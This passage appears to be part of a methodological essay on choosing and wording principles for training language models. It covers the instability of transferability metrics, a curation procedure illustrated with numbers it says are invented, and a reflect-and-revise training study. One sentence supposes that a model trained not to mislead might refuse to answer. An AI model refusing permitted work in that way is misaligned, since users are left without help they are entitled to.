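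Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, compared five such scores in 715,000 experiments, which they built by recombining results from about 440 fine-tuned models. Each experiment combined a pool of models, a new task and a measure of success, and ranked the five scores by how well they had predicted the results. The researchers then changed one component at a time. These are the average correlations between the rankings before and after the change:

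| What changed | Labelling every pixel | Classifying whole images |
|---|---|---|
| New task | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The best score also depended on the kind of task. A score called NLEEP came first in 73% of the image-classification experiments but only 4% of the pixel-labelling ones.

In another test, the researchers ranked 100 tasks by how well a single model would learn them. Simply counting the classes in each task predicted the results nearly as well as the best score, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.90. When every task had the same number of classes, the best score's correlation was only 0.54.

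*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) reports that an even simpler rule beat every transferability score on a widely used benchmark. The rule ranked the models in one fixed order, mostly by size, and ignored the new task. Its average correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the best transferability score. The fixed order may be based partly on the benchmark's known results, but its success shows that the benchmark hardly tested whether a score could match a model to a task. When the researchers removed the larger versions of the same designs, every score's correlation fell below 0.6 on most datasets. Differences in score were also hard to interpret. On one dataset, the same gap between two models' scores could mean a difference in accuracy of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

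Even the choice of sample can reverse a ranking. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026), one score rated the same model the most suitable for a breast ultrasound task on some random samples of only about 27 images, and the least suitable on another. The rankings from actual training were also unstable. One model came second by accuracy but eleventh by a measure better suited to uneven classes, and another came third, sixth or tenth depending on the training sample. Sometimes the models performed almost equally, as on a blood cell task where they all scored between 0.997 and 0.999.

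However, *Which Model to Transfer?* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study of ten language tasks in which such scores were more reliable than intuition for choosing a model.

Diagnostics for language models can vary just as much. For *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?* (2021), Aribandi, Tay and Metzler trained five copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. Scores on a likelihood test for religious stereotypes had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across the copies, although the copies performed almost equally well after fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks. A diagnostic result from one version of a starting model may therefore not hold for the next.

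A validation study for principles should repeat its main test with different conversations and a different measure of adherence. It should also report the size of the differences in adherence, because a correct ranking is of little use if every principle gains about the same amount.

### A curation procedure

Until someone runs such a study, developers can use diagnostics to find specific faults, which requires less evidence than ranking principles by how well a model will learn them. For example, if every response already satisfies a principle, a model can't learn anything from a pass-or-fail reward, whether or not pass rates predict adherence in general. The procedure below uses the ABC's rule on misleading the audience, and all its numbers are invented.

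The developer decides which norms the constitution must contain before computing any statistics, so as not to drop a vital norm because its statistics are poor. One of these norms is that answers must not mislead people, even by leaving something out. People then label some test cases, such as pairs of answers with and without an important press statement.

Next, the developer writes several wordings of the norm and makes three measurements for each. Several judge models each apply the wording to the labelled cases more than once. One judge also uses the wording to score eight of the starting model's answers to each of 200 questions about contested events. The developer then puts the wording in the prompt and counts how many answers keep the context a reader needs, using the same marking guide for every wording. With no rule in the prompt, 55% of answers keep that context.

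| Wording | Judges agree | Questions with both passes and failures | Answers that keep needed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not materially mislead the audience | 74% | 45% | 70% |
| Do not state anything false | 97% | 6% | 56% |
| Include any known fact that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion | 90% | 52% | 86% |

Checking agreement between judges can rule out a wording that different models interpret differently. The labelled cases show whether a shared interpretation is correct, and would reveal that the wording with the highest agreement lets misleading omissions pass.

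A developer can rule out a wording as a pass-or-fail reward for the current model and questions if few of the questions have both passes and failures. The wording about false statements had both on only 6% of questions, so it would give almost no training signal. The developer should also remove the needed context from some answers and check that the verdicts change.

When a model will be trained on answers sampled with the rule in the prompt, elicitation can rule out a wording of the rule. The wording about false statements barely changes the answers, while the third wording raises the share of good answers from 55% to 86%.

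A poor result is a reason to rewrite a principle before considering deleting it. If judges disagree about what "materially" means, the developer can define it or add an example. If every answer passes, the developer may only need harder questions. Deletion makes sense only if the norm was optional or another principle covers it. After rewriting, the developer should repeat the measurements on new questions, because the best-scoring of several wordings will have scored well partly by luck.

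Small training trials come last because they take the most compute. Suppose adherence varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points. With three runs for each of two wordings, their averages must differ by more than about nine points for the difference to be statistically significant. With five runs each, about six points is enough. Testing two wordings of all nine ABC norms, with three runs per wording and three shared control runs, would take 57 runs.

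The trials can rule out a wording that fails to change behaviour under the planned training method, at least for a small model. They should also check for side effects. A model trained to include every relevant fact might write answers that are far too long, and one trained not to mislead might refuse to answer. Trials of single norms can't show conflicts between them, so the developer needs a final trial of the whole list, preferably compared with a list in which each norm's wording is chosen at random.

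Stopping unpromising trials early would save money, but it is risky. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. The best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves but only 0.43 on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. No method reliably identified runs that would fail, so a flat start is weak evidence against a principle. Including related runs in the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%, so records of earlier trials are worth keeping. *TuneAhead* (2026) also predicts fine-tuning performance from short probes and statistics about the data, but its predictor does not assess safety.

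### Training a model to follow any principle

Developers could avoid some of this work by training a model to apply whatever principles it finds in its prompt. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to write a draft, check it against the stated principles and revise it if necessary. The models first learned this format from examples, most of which GPT-4.1 helped to write. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that a judge preferred to the draft, and penalised drafts that were worse than the starting model's answers. Each training question came with a random selection from 125 principles.

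The researchers tested the models on 16 principles kept out of training. A judge from a different model family preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the starting models, which had the same principles in their prompts. When the starting models were also told to critique and revise their answers, the trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of the time. Serious violations became less common in all five models. On principles for finance and medicine, which were further from the training data, the trained models won 51.5% to 90.5% of comparisons with the starting models, and the lowest rate was too close to 50% to show an improvement.

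People who compared some of the answers preferred the trained model 85.3% of the time, slightly less often than the judge did (91.3%). Part of the gain came from the trained models revising more often. When both versions of the smallest Olmo model revised their answers, the trained version won only 55% of comparisons, which is not clearly above chance. The trained models also generated about six times as many tokens as the starting models did with the principles alone.

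One of the five models also won about 77% of comparisons with a version trained by the original constitutional method. Neither had trained on the test principles, so the comparison favours a method designed for new principles and doesn't show which method would work better for a fixed list.

This approach suits an organisation like the ABC if it can put its rules in every prompt and expects to change them. Whether a model will learn a particular principle matters less here, but the wording still matters because the model has to interpret it. Bell and colleagues note that their method has no explicit way to prioritise one principle over another, and they did not test whether the models follow a principle that is absent from the prompt.

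Their experiment could also provide a small test of whether a model's existing adherence to a principle predicts how much it gains from training, because a judge scored responses on each principle separately. With 16 held-out principles, the correlation between the starting model's scores and the gains would need to exceed about 0.50 to be significant.
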